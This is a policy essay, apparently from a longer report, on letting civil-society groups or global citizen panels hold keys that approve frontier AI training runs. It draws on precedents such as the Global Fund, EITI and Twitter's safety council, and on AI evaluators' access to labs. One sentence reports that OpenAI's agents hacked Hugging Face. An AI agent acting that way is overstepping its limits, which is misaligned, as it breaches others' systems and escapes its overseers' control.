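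Some applicants would be government-organised NGOs, or GONGOs, which present themselves as independent but take direction from the state. China's only legal national union federation, for instance, answers to the Communist Party. It has more members than any other union body in the world, so it would easily pass a test of age or size.

A better test is whether a group has publicly fought its government over something the government cared about. A patient government could stage a few disputes with an NGO it had set up itself, but a ten-year record of them would be hard to fake.

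Governments can use foreign-agent laws to shut down groups that pass this test. Russia's 2012 law required non-profits to register as "foreign agents" if they received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. In December 2021, Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, for breaking the law's labelling rules. One respondent told CIVICUS that groups may fear de-registration if they criticise governments' use of AI.

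Lawmakers have reason to examine groups' foreign funding, since a rival state would want a say over another country's clusters. A keyholder law should exclude groups that a foreign government directs, but a foreign grant alone should not disqualify a group. Otherwise, groups in countries with few local donors could never qualify, and a government could remove a keyholder by finding a single foreign grant.

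### Who pays the campaigners

Company money is hard to keep out because an industry can fund groups that are legally non-profits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

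AI donors have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours safeguards. If any non-profit active in AI policy could apply for a key, a developer could fund an applicant on either side.

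Donors also influence which groups survive long enough to apply. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that money is plentiful for people who build guardrails with AI providers or governments, but disappears once they suggest that policing or welfare may not need AI at all. A rule requiring years of work on AI would therefore favour groups whose views funders already liked.

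An entry rule could still set some conditions:

- The group has existed for at least five years.
- No government or AI company chooses any of its leaders.
- No company, government or private donor supplies more than a tenth of its income, counting free computing at its market price.
- The group shows its full accounts to a court, which can keep donors' names secret if publication would put them in danger.

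The limit on donors would exclude the most groups. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, identifies Coefficient Giving as the main funder of non-profit work on AI and notes that this funder's main backers are investors in Anthropic. Many AI safety groups would presumably not qualify. A fee on permit applications could replace some of this money, but keyholders would then depend on whoever set the fee.

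### Evaluators as keyholders

Independent evaluators know more about frontier models than most other candidates. METR, one of the best known, is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use many free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models.

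Other research groups take a different approach to funding. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from companies such as Google. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work.

Gyges argues that even METR is not independent. METR receives free tokens worth millions of dollars, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and an organisation of about 35 people cannot watch one that employs thousands. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A key that the company could not take away would answer this last objection, but not the others.

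METR acknowledges the drawbacks of depending on companies for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withdraw silently partway through. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it challenged only some of the companies' redactions, but it stands by the report's conclusions.

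Access has improved since then. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access.

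But companies still control what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. An evaluator with a key could at least act on evidence it wasn't allowed to publish, by refusing to sign.

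OpenAI admitted four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

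OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

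An evaluator with a key could respond to limits on its access by withholding its signature, which would give the company a strong reason to open its files. However, an evaluator that both audited a model and held a key would be approving its own work. One evaluator could audit while another held the key, though the field is so small that the two would probably know each other.

### The dispute over talking to METR

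Evaluators also need employees willing to talk. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

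OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

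The three researchers feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access, but METR got a new agreement in November. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to tell an outsider something awkward. A keyholder law should give staff a legal right to speak to a keyholder's investigators, and a court should be able to review any dismissal that follows.

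### Choosing among the qualified

If the government appoints the keyholder, it can pick a loyal group or a weak one. An election among registered groups takes that choice away from the government but gives power to whoever can register the most groups. If 120 genuine groups vote, somebody who has set up 121 shell organisations can outvote them. The five-year rule would slow this down, though a company or government that plans ahead could wait five years.

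If the key rotates among groups, nobody has to choose who holds it next. But everyone knows whose turn is coming, so a developer could delay a doubtful request until a sympathetic group had the key.

A lottery among qualified groups avoids that problem if the list is long. If the list had only eight groups, an attacker could cultivate all of them. Even on a long list, shell organisations would help an attacker. With ten of them listed alongside 40 genuine groups, the attacker would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the key.

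Shared donors create a similar risk. If 12 of 40 groups depend on the same foundation, a lottery has a 30 per cent chance of choosing one of them as keyholder. Giving the 12 a single shared entry cuts this to one in 29, or about 3 per cent, but it is unfair to any of them that regularly defy the foundation. A lottery still seems the best of these methods, as long as the government does not control the list.

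### Does the key belong to the person or the group?

If the key belongs to a named person, the group's board cannot order a signature, but the person could leave for a job at an AI company and take the key. If it belongs to the organisation, anyone who wins control of the board also gets the key. The organisation could instead hold the keyholder seat and name one person to sign for a fixed term. Only a court could remove that person early, and a signer who resigned from the organisation would have to return the key.

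A government might also shut down the whole organisation. Drawing reserve groups in advance, as for a citizen panel, would stop ministers from naming the successor, but they could keep closing groups until a loyal one held the key. If a third of the reserves were loyal to the government, three closures would give it about a 70 per cent chance of reaching a loyal group. A group should keep its key until an independent court has upheld its closure, and its staff would need pay and a safe place to work in the meantime.

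## How have civil-society seats on governing boards fared?

A group that held a key would share decisions with governments and companies that have far more money and staff. Campaigners already serve with them on international boards and industry panels. On some of these bodies their votes can stop a decision, but on others they can only advise.

### One vote short at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria collects money mainly from governments and spends it on treatment and prevention in poorer countries. Its bylaws (2022) divide the 20 voting board members into two groups of ten. The first group has eight donors, a business representative and a private foundation. The second has seven developing countries and three civil-society members. Of these three, one comes from an NGO in a developing country, one comes from an NGO in a developed country, and one represents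 an NGO and either has HIV or belongs to a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

If the Global Fund's board can't reach consensus, a motion needs two-thirds of those present in each of its two voting groups. The three civil-society members sit in a group of ten with developing countries. When all ten attend, seven must agree, so four can block a motion. The civil-society members therefore need only one developing country to join them to block a motion that the other 16 board members support. If only eight members of the group attend, six must agree, and the three can block a motion on their own. The Global Fund uses the same rule to confirm its executive director.

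The board has been careful with this balance. Garmaise reports in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board* that when the board had to make room for new donor governments, it gave them a non-voting seat.

Each constituency chooses its own representatives, though the board can set minimum standards. GFAN (2025), a network of groups that campaign for the fund, lists a board member, an alternate and a supporting contact for each of the three delegations. It adds that someone from the AIDS charity Sidaction sat in France's delegation, so campaigners could express their views among the donors but had no vote of their own there.

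The delegations learn enough to keep other groups informed. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) briefs organisations outside the meeting on running costs, the search for an executive director and cooperation with the vaccine alliance Gavi. Because a civil-society keyholder would see trade secrets, it could not report back as freely, and the groups it represented would find it harder to judge its work.

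There seems to be no well-known case of the holders of the three seats blocking a motion, perhaps because they rarely find a fourth vote. But the board has to seek consensus before it votes, so four members could also get a proposal rewritten by threatening to block it, and a voting record would not show that.

Some of the fund's other rules weaken the civil-society seats. The board can approve a motion without a meeting unless four members of one group object. A motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object, so civil-society members would need the support of a developing country and four members of the donor group to block it. Between meetings, the chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions, and the chair decides if they disagree.

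The board can also amend the bylaws at any time. Seven developing countries make up more than two-thirds of their group, so if all seven agreed with the donors, they could apparently abolish the three civil-society seats even if everyone holding those seats objected. A Swiss regulator would presumably have to approve the change. Civil-society groups holding a compute key would need stronger protection against removal.

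### A constituency with its own veto

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets rules for disclosing what governments earn from oil, gas and mining. Its board has a chair, nine members from countries, six from companies and five from civil society. Under the articles of EITI (2023), a contested resolution needs 13 votes, including at least a third of the members from each constituency.

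A resolution needs support from at least a third of the five civil-society members, which rounds up to two. Four of them can therefore block it by refusing, even if the other 17 board members support it. The companies would need five of their six members to block it. This is close to the signing rule that requires at least one lay signature, except that support from one civil-society member is not enough.

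These members also do much of the board's ordinary work. At a March 2017 board meeting in Bogotá, civil-society members presented reports on reporting rules and on the organisation's finances (EITI 2017). One of them, Oleksiy Orlovsky, had objected when a committee wanted to suspend Tajikistan by circular, without a meeting, complaining that members could not see one another's comments on a circular. The board discussed Tajikistan in person and still suspended it. Keyholders who sign remotely would have the same problem unless they could read each other's objections.

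### Eleven names for ten places

If civil society holds a veto, it matters who counts as civil society. EITI's members elect its board every three years from candidates that each constituency nominates. Before the February 2016 election in Lima, Publish What You Pay (2016), a coalition of transparency campaigners, set up a committee to choose civil society's candidates. Half of the committee came from outside the coalition, as did three of the ten people it chose for the five seats and five alternates. Another organisation thought the coalition should not control civil society's representation, and nominated someone else.

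Clare Short, the outgoing chair, writes in *What really happened in Lima over the civil society elections* that she had legal advice that only the members' meeting could reject a nomination, so she let all 11 names stand. She then asked the rival organisation to withdraw its candidate, and says the coalition knew this would happen. The coalition regarded the extra name as interference in civil society's right to choose its own representatives. More than 100 civil-society delegates boycotted the meeting, and Oxfam America describes them chanting "No number 6!" in the conference hall.

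The minutes from EITI (2016) describe the withdrawal as a last-minute decision, which fits the coalition's complaint that it came too late for the protesters to rejoin. Short continued the meeting without the protesters, and the meeting elected the coalition's ten nominees. In a statement two days later, the civil-society members called the meeting's decisions invalid and demanded a review and clearer nomination rules, but also ratified the new board.

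The boycott did not stop the election, but it may have helped improve the process. EITI asked its constituencies to review their guidelines in 2018. For the 2023 board, an advisory group chose civil society's nominees against written criteria. CBI's *Selection of Civil Society Representatives on the International EITI Board (2023-2026)* (2023) reports that nobody complained during the two-week complaints period. One member of that board, Olena Pavlenko, chaired its governance committee and has won a second term lasting until 2029, according to DiXi Group's *Olena Pavlenko re-elected to the Board of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*.

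Choosing a keyholder by lottery from a list of qualified groups would avoid a dispute over nominations, but could cause a similar dispute over which groups belong on the list.

### Azerbaijan walks away

EITI requires member governments to let civil society take part freely. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, EITI downgraded Azerbaijan in April 2015 because of restrictions on campaigners, the first time it had downgraded a country. In October 2016 the EITI board gave the government until the board's next meeting to make three changes. EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017) lists them: groups should no longer have to renew proof of registration every two years or register grants with the justice ministry, and foreign donors should no longer have to register each grant.

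President Ilham Aliyev told EITI's chair that he would not change the legislation. Many NGOs friendly to his government also lobbied EITI on its behalf, according to Turan's *EITI Board meeting has no consensus on Azerbaijan*. Independent Azerbaijani groups disagreed among themselves because some saw EITI as the only space they had left.

When the EITI board met in Bogotá, its members from civil society and from countries implementing the standard argued for suspending Azerbaijan. Most company representatives wanted to avoid suspension, warning that Azerbaijan might leave and local campaigners would lose EITI's support. The chair told opponents to come back the next day with an alternative that the rules allowed. The board ultimately suspended Azerbaijan, though the oil and gas companies still objected and the Ukrainian and American members abstained.

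Civil society could not have done this alone. It had allies among the governments, and a written rule required suspension if the deadline was missed. Oil and gas companies also held only three of the six company seats, which would be too few to block a decision under the 2023 articles. The rule may have mattered more than the votes, because opponents had to argue against a standard they had already accepted. A civil-society keyholder would be stronger if the permit rules listed in advance what a developer had to prove.

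Azerbaijan quit the next day. RFE/RL's *Baku Quits Natural-Resources Group EITI After Suspension* quotes the head of its State Oil Fund calling the decision "unfair". The companies had been right about the risk of withdrawal, and leaving does not seem to have hurt the government much. APA's *EBRD pushes on with Azerbaijan gas loan* reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development was still moving ahead with finance for a $40 billion gas pipeline project, and that the bank's president criticised EITI's criteria. The pressure did not free the campaigners either. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Suspended Over Rights Crackdown* (2017) notes that the authorities had jailed a popular anti-corruption journalist, Mehman Huseynov, earlier that month.

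### A voice without a vote

In February 2014 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, began talks between companies and privacy advocates on a voluntary code for facial recognition. All nine advocates who had stayed throughout walked out in June 2015. EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) explains that industry representatives could not agree on any situation in which a company should need permission to identify someone, not even when that person is a stranger walking down a public street.

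The agency said the talks would continue, and one industry participant thought the companies could reach agreement without the advocates. Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that the process was flawed from the start because companies had no incentive to accept limits. Alvaro Bedoya, another of the nine, said state laws and business sense had already led most leading companies to leave facial recognition off until customers turned it on. He also said that nobody could call the talks a "multistakeholder" process once the consumer groups had left, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. The companies therefore lost some credibility because of the walkout, but they could still write the code.

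Access Now, a digital-rights group, had a similar experience at the Partnership on AI, a forum for technology companies, researchers and campaigners. It joined in the hope of influencing companies' behaviour but resigned in October 2020, after about a year, and the partnership continued without it. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The partnership's director replied that it worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*.

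A blocking vote might not have kept Access Now in the partnership. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while other members held radically different views. It could have used the vote to stop papers it disliked, but not to make the others adopt the ban.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council depended completely on the company. Twitter set it up in 2016 to advise on problems such as hate speech and child exploitation, and about 100 organisations belonged to it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company stopped consulting the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. Three members resigned publicly in December and faced online attacks after Musk amplified criticism of them. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) reports that the remaining members asked Twitter to stop misrepresenting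 their role. Twitter disbanded the council by email the same day, less than an hour before a meeting.

Twitter told the CPJ (2022), a press-freedom group on the council, that it would still talk to partners individually or in small groups. That would make it easier for a company to choose whom it listened to. AI companies have since given some outsiders much better access, but the assessors who entered OpenAI in November 2026 were there to examine its work rather than vote on its board.

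### When campaigners leave

| Body | Who chose the civil-society members | Could they block? | What they learned | What followed dissent | What leaving would cost, or did cost, the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Their own constituencies | Yes, with one developing country | Enough to brief outside groups on budgets and appointments | No well-known block | Little, as the board keeps its quorum |
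| EITI | Their own constituency, after a dispute in 2016 | Yes, if four of five refuse | Board papers and committee work | They helped to get Azerbaijan suspended | The board could pass nothing |
| Facial recognition talks | The groups themselves | No | The companies' negotiating positions | The talks continued | Some credibility |
| Partnership on AI | Each member organisation | No | Little through systematic consultation | Access Now resigned | Little that is visible |
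| Twitter's council | Twitter | No | What staff chose to share | Online attacks, then closure | Nothing obvious |

The two boards on which civil society has votes handle absences very differently. At the Global Fund, if civil-society members walk out, a motion they oppose becomes easier to pass. Suppose each of the seven developing countries has an independent 10 per cent chance of opposing a motion. If the three civil-society members stay and vote against it, they need one ally to block it, and the chance of getting one is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.9^7). If they leave, five of the remaining seven members must agree, so blocking the motion would take three countries, and the chance of that is under 3 per cent.

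EITI's 2023 articles make a walkout much more powerful. The board cannot pass a resolution unless at least one civil-society member is present, and a members' meeting needs a third of the members from each constituency. A boycott like the one in Lima could now stop an election if enough members joined it. It could also block an amendment to remove the civil-society veto, which might otherwise pass, since amending the articles appears to need only two-thirds of the members present.

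A compulsory signature on a compute permit would work like EITI's quorum. If any two of three signatures were enough, two groups could proceed if the third were absent, as the companies in the facial recognition talks expected to do.

But none of these bodies controlled a machine. Azerbaijan could keep selling gas and Twitter could stay online whatever the campaigners did. A key would give a group far more leverage than any of these seats did, but it would also give a government or company far more reason to threaten the group, buy it or abolish its role. The five cases offer little evidence about how well a group would resist such pressure. They also don't show how much votes mattered apart from other differences, such as how much each body needed campaigners to look legitimate.

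The other keyholders would not tolerate an empty seat for long, so the law would have to provide for replacing a group that stopped taking part. EITI has a sensible rule for board members who miss two meetings in a row. The board can require a replacement, but the member's own constituency chooses the new person.

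## Could keyholders be drawn from the whole world?

The civil-society members of the Global Fund and EITI boards come from several continents, but the citizen panels in the earlier examples each drew their members from one country. Most frontier clusters are in the United States or China, while the models trained there affect people everywhere. A national panel might approve a model for hacking foreign power grids, or for spying on a foreign population, because none of its members would be harmed by it.

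Suppose 70 per cent of Americans would sign a permit, but only 20 per cent of people elsewhere would. A random panel of 25 Americans that needs 13 votes would approve it about 98 per cent of the time. A panel of 25 drawn from the whole world, where Americans are about 4 per cent of the population, would approve it about 0.1 per cent of the time. The global panel is an improvement if people elsewhere refuse because they fear becoming victims. It is much less of an improvement if they just want a rival's cluster to stand idle, since Americans would suffer most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

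If the lock is meant to prevent coups, a better argument for a worldwide panel is that most of its members would live beyond a president's reach. A president can send police or tax inspectors to the homes of a national panel. Landemore and Tang also want a global assembly partly because it would depend on neither Washington nor Beijing. But each member would live under some government, and many governments treat their citizens worse than the American one does.

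### A hundred points on a map

Nobody has a list of the world's people, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, the first worldwide citizens' assembly, started with a map. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they drew 100 points by lottery, using NASA data on population density, which gave crowded districts a better chance of being chosen than empty ones.

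The points fell in 49 countries and territories. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation whose lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, lists 18 points each for China and India and five for the United States. Japan, Mexico, Haiti and the Pacific islands got none, though Haiti and the Pacific islands are among the places most exposed to climate change. A compute panel could miss important places in the same way. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has only about 0.3 per cent of the world's people, so a draw of 100 would leave it out about three times in four.

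A local organisation near each point, called a community host, then looked for four to six candidates within a 200-kilometre radius, an area nearly the size of England. A second lottery chose one person per point from the resulting pool of 675, so that the group matched the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change.

Local recruitment was the weakest step. Hosts were supposed to approach strangers in the street or door to door. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places. One Latin American host thought it too dangerous to stop people in the street, and hosts in authoritarian states found it difficult to approach random people about a political event. Some members told Curato and colleagues in interviews that their hosts were friends or people they had met in language classes.

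The organisers published the code for the first lottery and streamed the draw live. But even a full check of the draw wouldn't show whether a host had filled the pool with allies, so an attacker who controlled a host could choose that point's keyholder. The hosts in China also formed a single cluster with its own coordinator, so pressure on one organisation might have influenced 18 seats. Organisers of a keyholder lottery could instead number the buildings on satellite images, pick some at random for one team to visit, and send a second team to recheck some of the visits. This would work only where the government let both teams in.

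### Ninety-eight people finished

The members met online 20 times between October and December 2021, for 68 hours. Only two of the 100 dropped out, according to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. Germany's food assembly lost a far larger share of its members.

The hosts probably deserve much of the credit. They supplied tablets, internet connections and translation, and one gave vitamins to a member who stayed up late for the sessions and got up early for work. A woman in South America rode a motorbike 12 kilometres to join from her host's village, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

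Each assembly member received $600, or just under $9 an hour. These payments totaled $60,000, excluding the much larger cost of supporting the members. Hosts handed out the money, and a few members did not receive the full amount. For someone earning $10 a day, $600 is two months' income, and a $10,000 bribe would be nearly three years' income. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make far more tempting offers to some keyholders than to others.

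The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64 per cent needed a translator. English was the common language, and the quality of translation varied. One evaluator saw translators reduce long speeches to a single sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's translator was giving a different opinion from the one the speaker had expressed. On a compute panel, a mistake like that could hide the only warning about a dangerous run. Two translators per language could check each other, and members who share a language could discuss the file among themselves first, as Curato and colleagues suggest for future assemblies.

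About a third of the members had never been to school or had left before the age of twelve, as in the world's population. A similar share did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet nobody seems to have argued the sceptics' case in the discussions that the evaluators studied. Curato and colleagues think the choice of experts may have narrowed the debate. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers, and they had little chance to question the experts, most of whom spoke in recorded videos. Keyholders who behaved like this would probably sign whatever the experts recommended.

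The assembly presented a declaration at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and the UN secretary-general endorsed the project. *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023), written by two of the organisers, concedes that the assembly's effect on institutions was probably limited. No government had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it.

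### From food to AI

A second worldwide assembly met online between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories took part and spent 42 hours on the subject. The method was much the same, except that each host had to find five to ten candidates.

This assembly had a closer link to governments. In November 2025 Brazil, as president of that year's UN climate conference, launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies with a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised ordinary people a "direct, formal role" in climate policy. The organisers presented the assembly's 22 recommendations at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, but it is too early to know whether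 governments will act on them.

Some of the same people now want a citizens' track in the UN's talks on AI. They published a white paper on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). They propose that communities around the world hold their own assemblies on AI, and that international bodies create "docking points" where officials would hear and consider the results. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that public participation can cut through geopolitical deadlock and make institutions harder to capture. The 2021 assembly cannot confirm the claim about capture, because it had no power that would have given anyone a reason to capture it.

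The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the dialogue's recurring themes, among them unequal access to AI, human rights and cooperation between governments and other groups. It does not list citizens' assemblies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign has since sent recommendations for the next dialogue and scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Even if assemblies had a formal way to contribute to the dialogue, officials could still ignore what they heard.

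### Four Americans in a hundred

The table shows roughly how a lottery would distribute 100 seats in proportion to today's world population of about 8.3 billion. The last column uses Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, which covered only a fraction of the world's total.

| | Population | Seats out of 100 | Share of computing power in known AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | 18 | Under 5% |
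| China | 1.41 billion | 17 | About 15% |
| European Union | 450 million | 5 | About 5% |
| United States | 350 million | 4 | About 75% |
| Everyone else | 4.6 billion | 56 | Under 5% |

The United States, with three-quarters of the computing power, would get four seats. If bargaining power determines who holds keys, as Aarne and Petrie expect, the US government would have little reason to accept such a panel. It might agree if a worldwide panel had the same power over Chinese clusters, but China would then have to let foreigners veto its training runs.

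A smaller panel would be easier to run but could not represent the world. A random draw of twelve people would include no Americans about 60 per cent of the time.

### Members whose governments can punish them

Curato and colleagues protected the people they interviewed by identifying members only by region and withholding the names of interviewers who could have given away a member's country. The Global Assembly also told members not to take screenshots, because some might wish to stay anonymous. These members had only discussed the climate, and a keyholder who refused a run that their own government wanted would be in far more danger, as might their family.

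Hiding the votes would also be difficult. In 2021, members sat with a host and often a translator during discussions, and the police could question the host or translator afterwards. Members would have to vote alone, and those who cannot read would need a device with recorded instructions.

If the government of a large country managed to control its citizens' votes, it could often decide the outcome. The table assumes that a panel of 100 needs 51 votes, that one government dictates 17 members' votes, and that the other members decide independently.

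| Request | No interference | 17 controlled votes | 5 controlled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: others sign 60% of the time, controlled members refuse | 97% approved | 44% approved | 91% approved |
| Dangerous: others sign 40% of the time, controlled members sign | 2% approved | 47% approved | 6% approved |

The last column shows the effect of limiting each country to five seats. This limit removes most of the danger, but it would leave Chinese and Indian citizens with less than a third of the seats they deserve based on population, even if their governments never interfered.

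The organisers could also leave out countries that do not allow free recruitment. The 2021 assembly's coordinators found that official approval for such an online event took at least a year in some authoritarian states. But leaving out China would exclude about one person in six, and the Chinese government would have no reason to trust the panel's judgement. The organisers could recruit Chinese emigrants instead. Police in China could not reach these members but could still reach their relatives there, and emigrants may have quite different views from people who stayed.

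### Foreigners reading the file

Even a willing host government would struggle to show its secrets to such a panel. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, even if the meeting takes place in California. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese keyholder who kept a foreign developer's secrets might be breaking the law at home. If every member also had a host or translator, about 200 people would see each file. A worldwide panel would therefore have to rely on cryptographic proofs and public summaries.

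The host government would also control the building, so it could cut off the power to stop a run the panel had approved. Forcing through a run the panel had refused would be harder, because the government would have to break into sealed chips or replace them. But the United States has legal authority over the companies that design most of the world's AI chips, and could order them to make new ones that ignore the foreign key. The panel could not prevent this, though its members could warn their own countries if they found out.

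### A narrower key

A worldwide panel would be badly suited to approving individual runs because it would need weeks of notice and time to translate every document. Meeting times are also hard to arrange. The 2021 assembly held its full meetings at noon UTC on Saturdays, which is four or five in the morning in California. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* describes Ahmad Marzuki, an Indonesian fisherman who is usually out on the water by three in the morning.

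A global panel could hold a key only for rare changes to the chips' rules, such as an update that removes a country's citizen panel from the list of signers or lifts a ban on using the chips for cyberattacks abroad. These decisions can wait a few months, involve few trade secrets, and affect foreigners directly. A president who wanted to abolish the national panel would then need consent from people he could not easily threaten. The key should not cover ordinary security fixes, because a hostile government could use the panel members from its country to block a fix for a known security flaw.

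Several regional panels could each hold a key. If approval required three of five regional keys, a government that captured one panel could neither force an approval nor block one. Each panel would need fewer languages than a global panel and could meet at reasonable hours. Regional panels would still need a limit on seats per country, since China has more than four-fifths of East Asia's people and India about seven-tenths of South Asia's.

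Connected by Data's idea of local dialogues under a common framework suggests a version in which foreigners hold no keys. A worldwide assembly would agree on a short list of harms that no permit may allow, and each national panel would apply the list to the clusters in its own country. A national panel could see more of the evidence and decide faster than one with foreign members. But it might interpret the list loosely when its own country stood to gain, so a few foreign observers should be able to attend its hearings and publish their objections. Governments would also fight over who sat on any expert body that commissioned the worldwide assembly.
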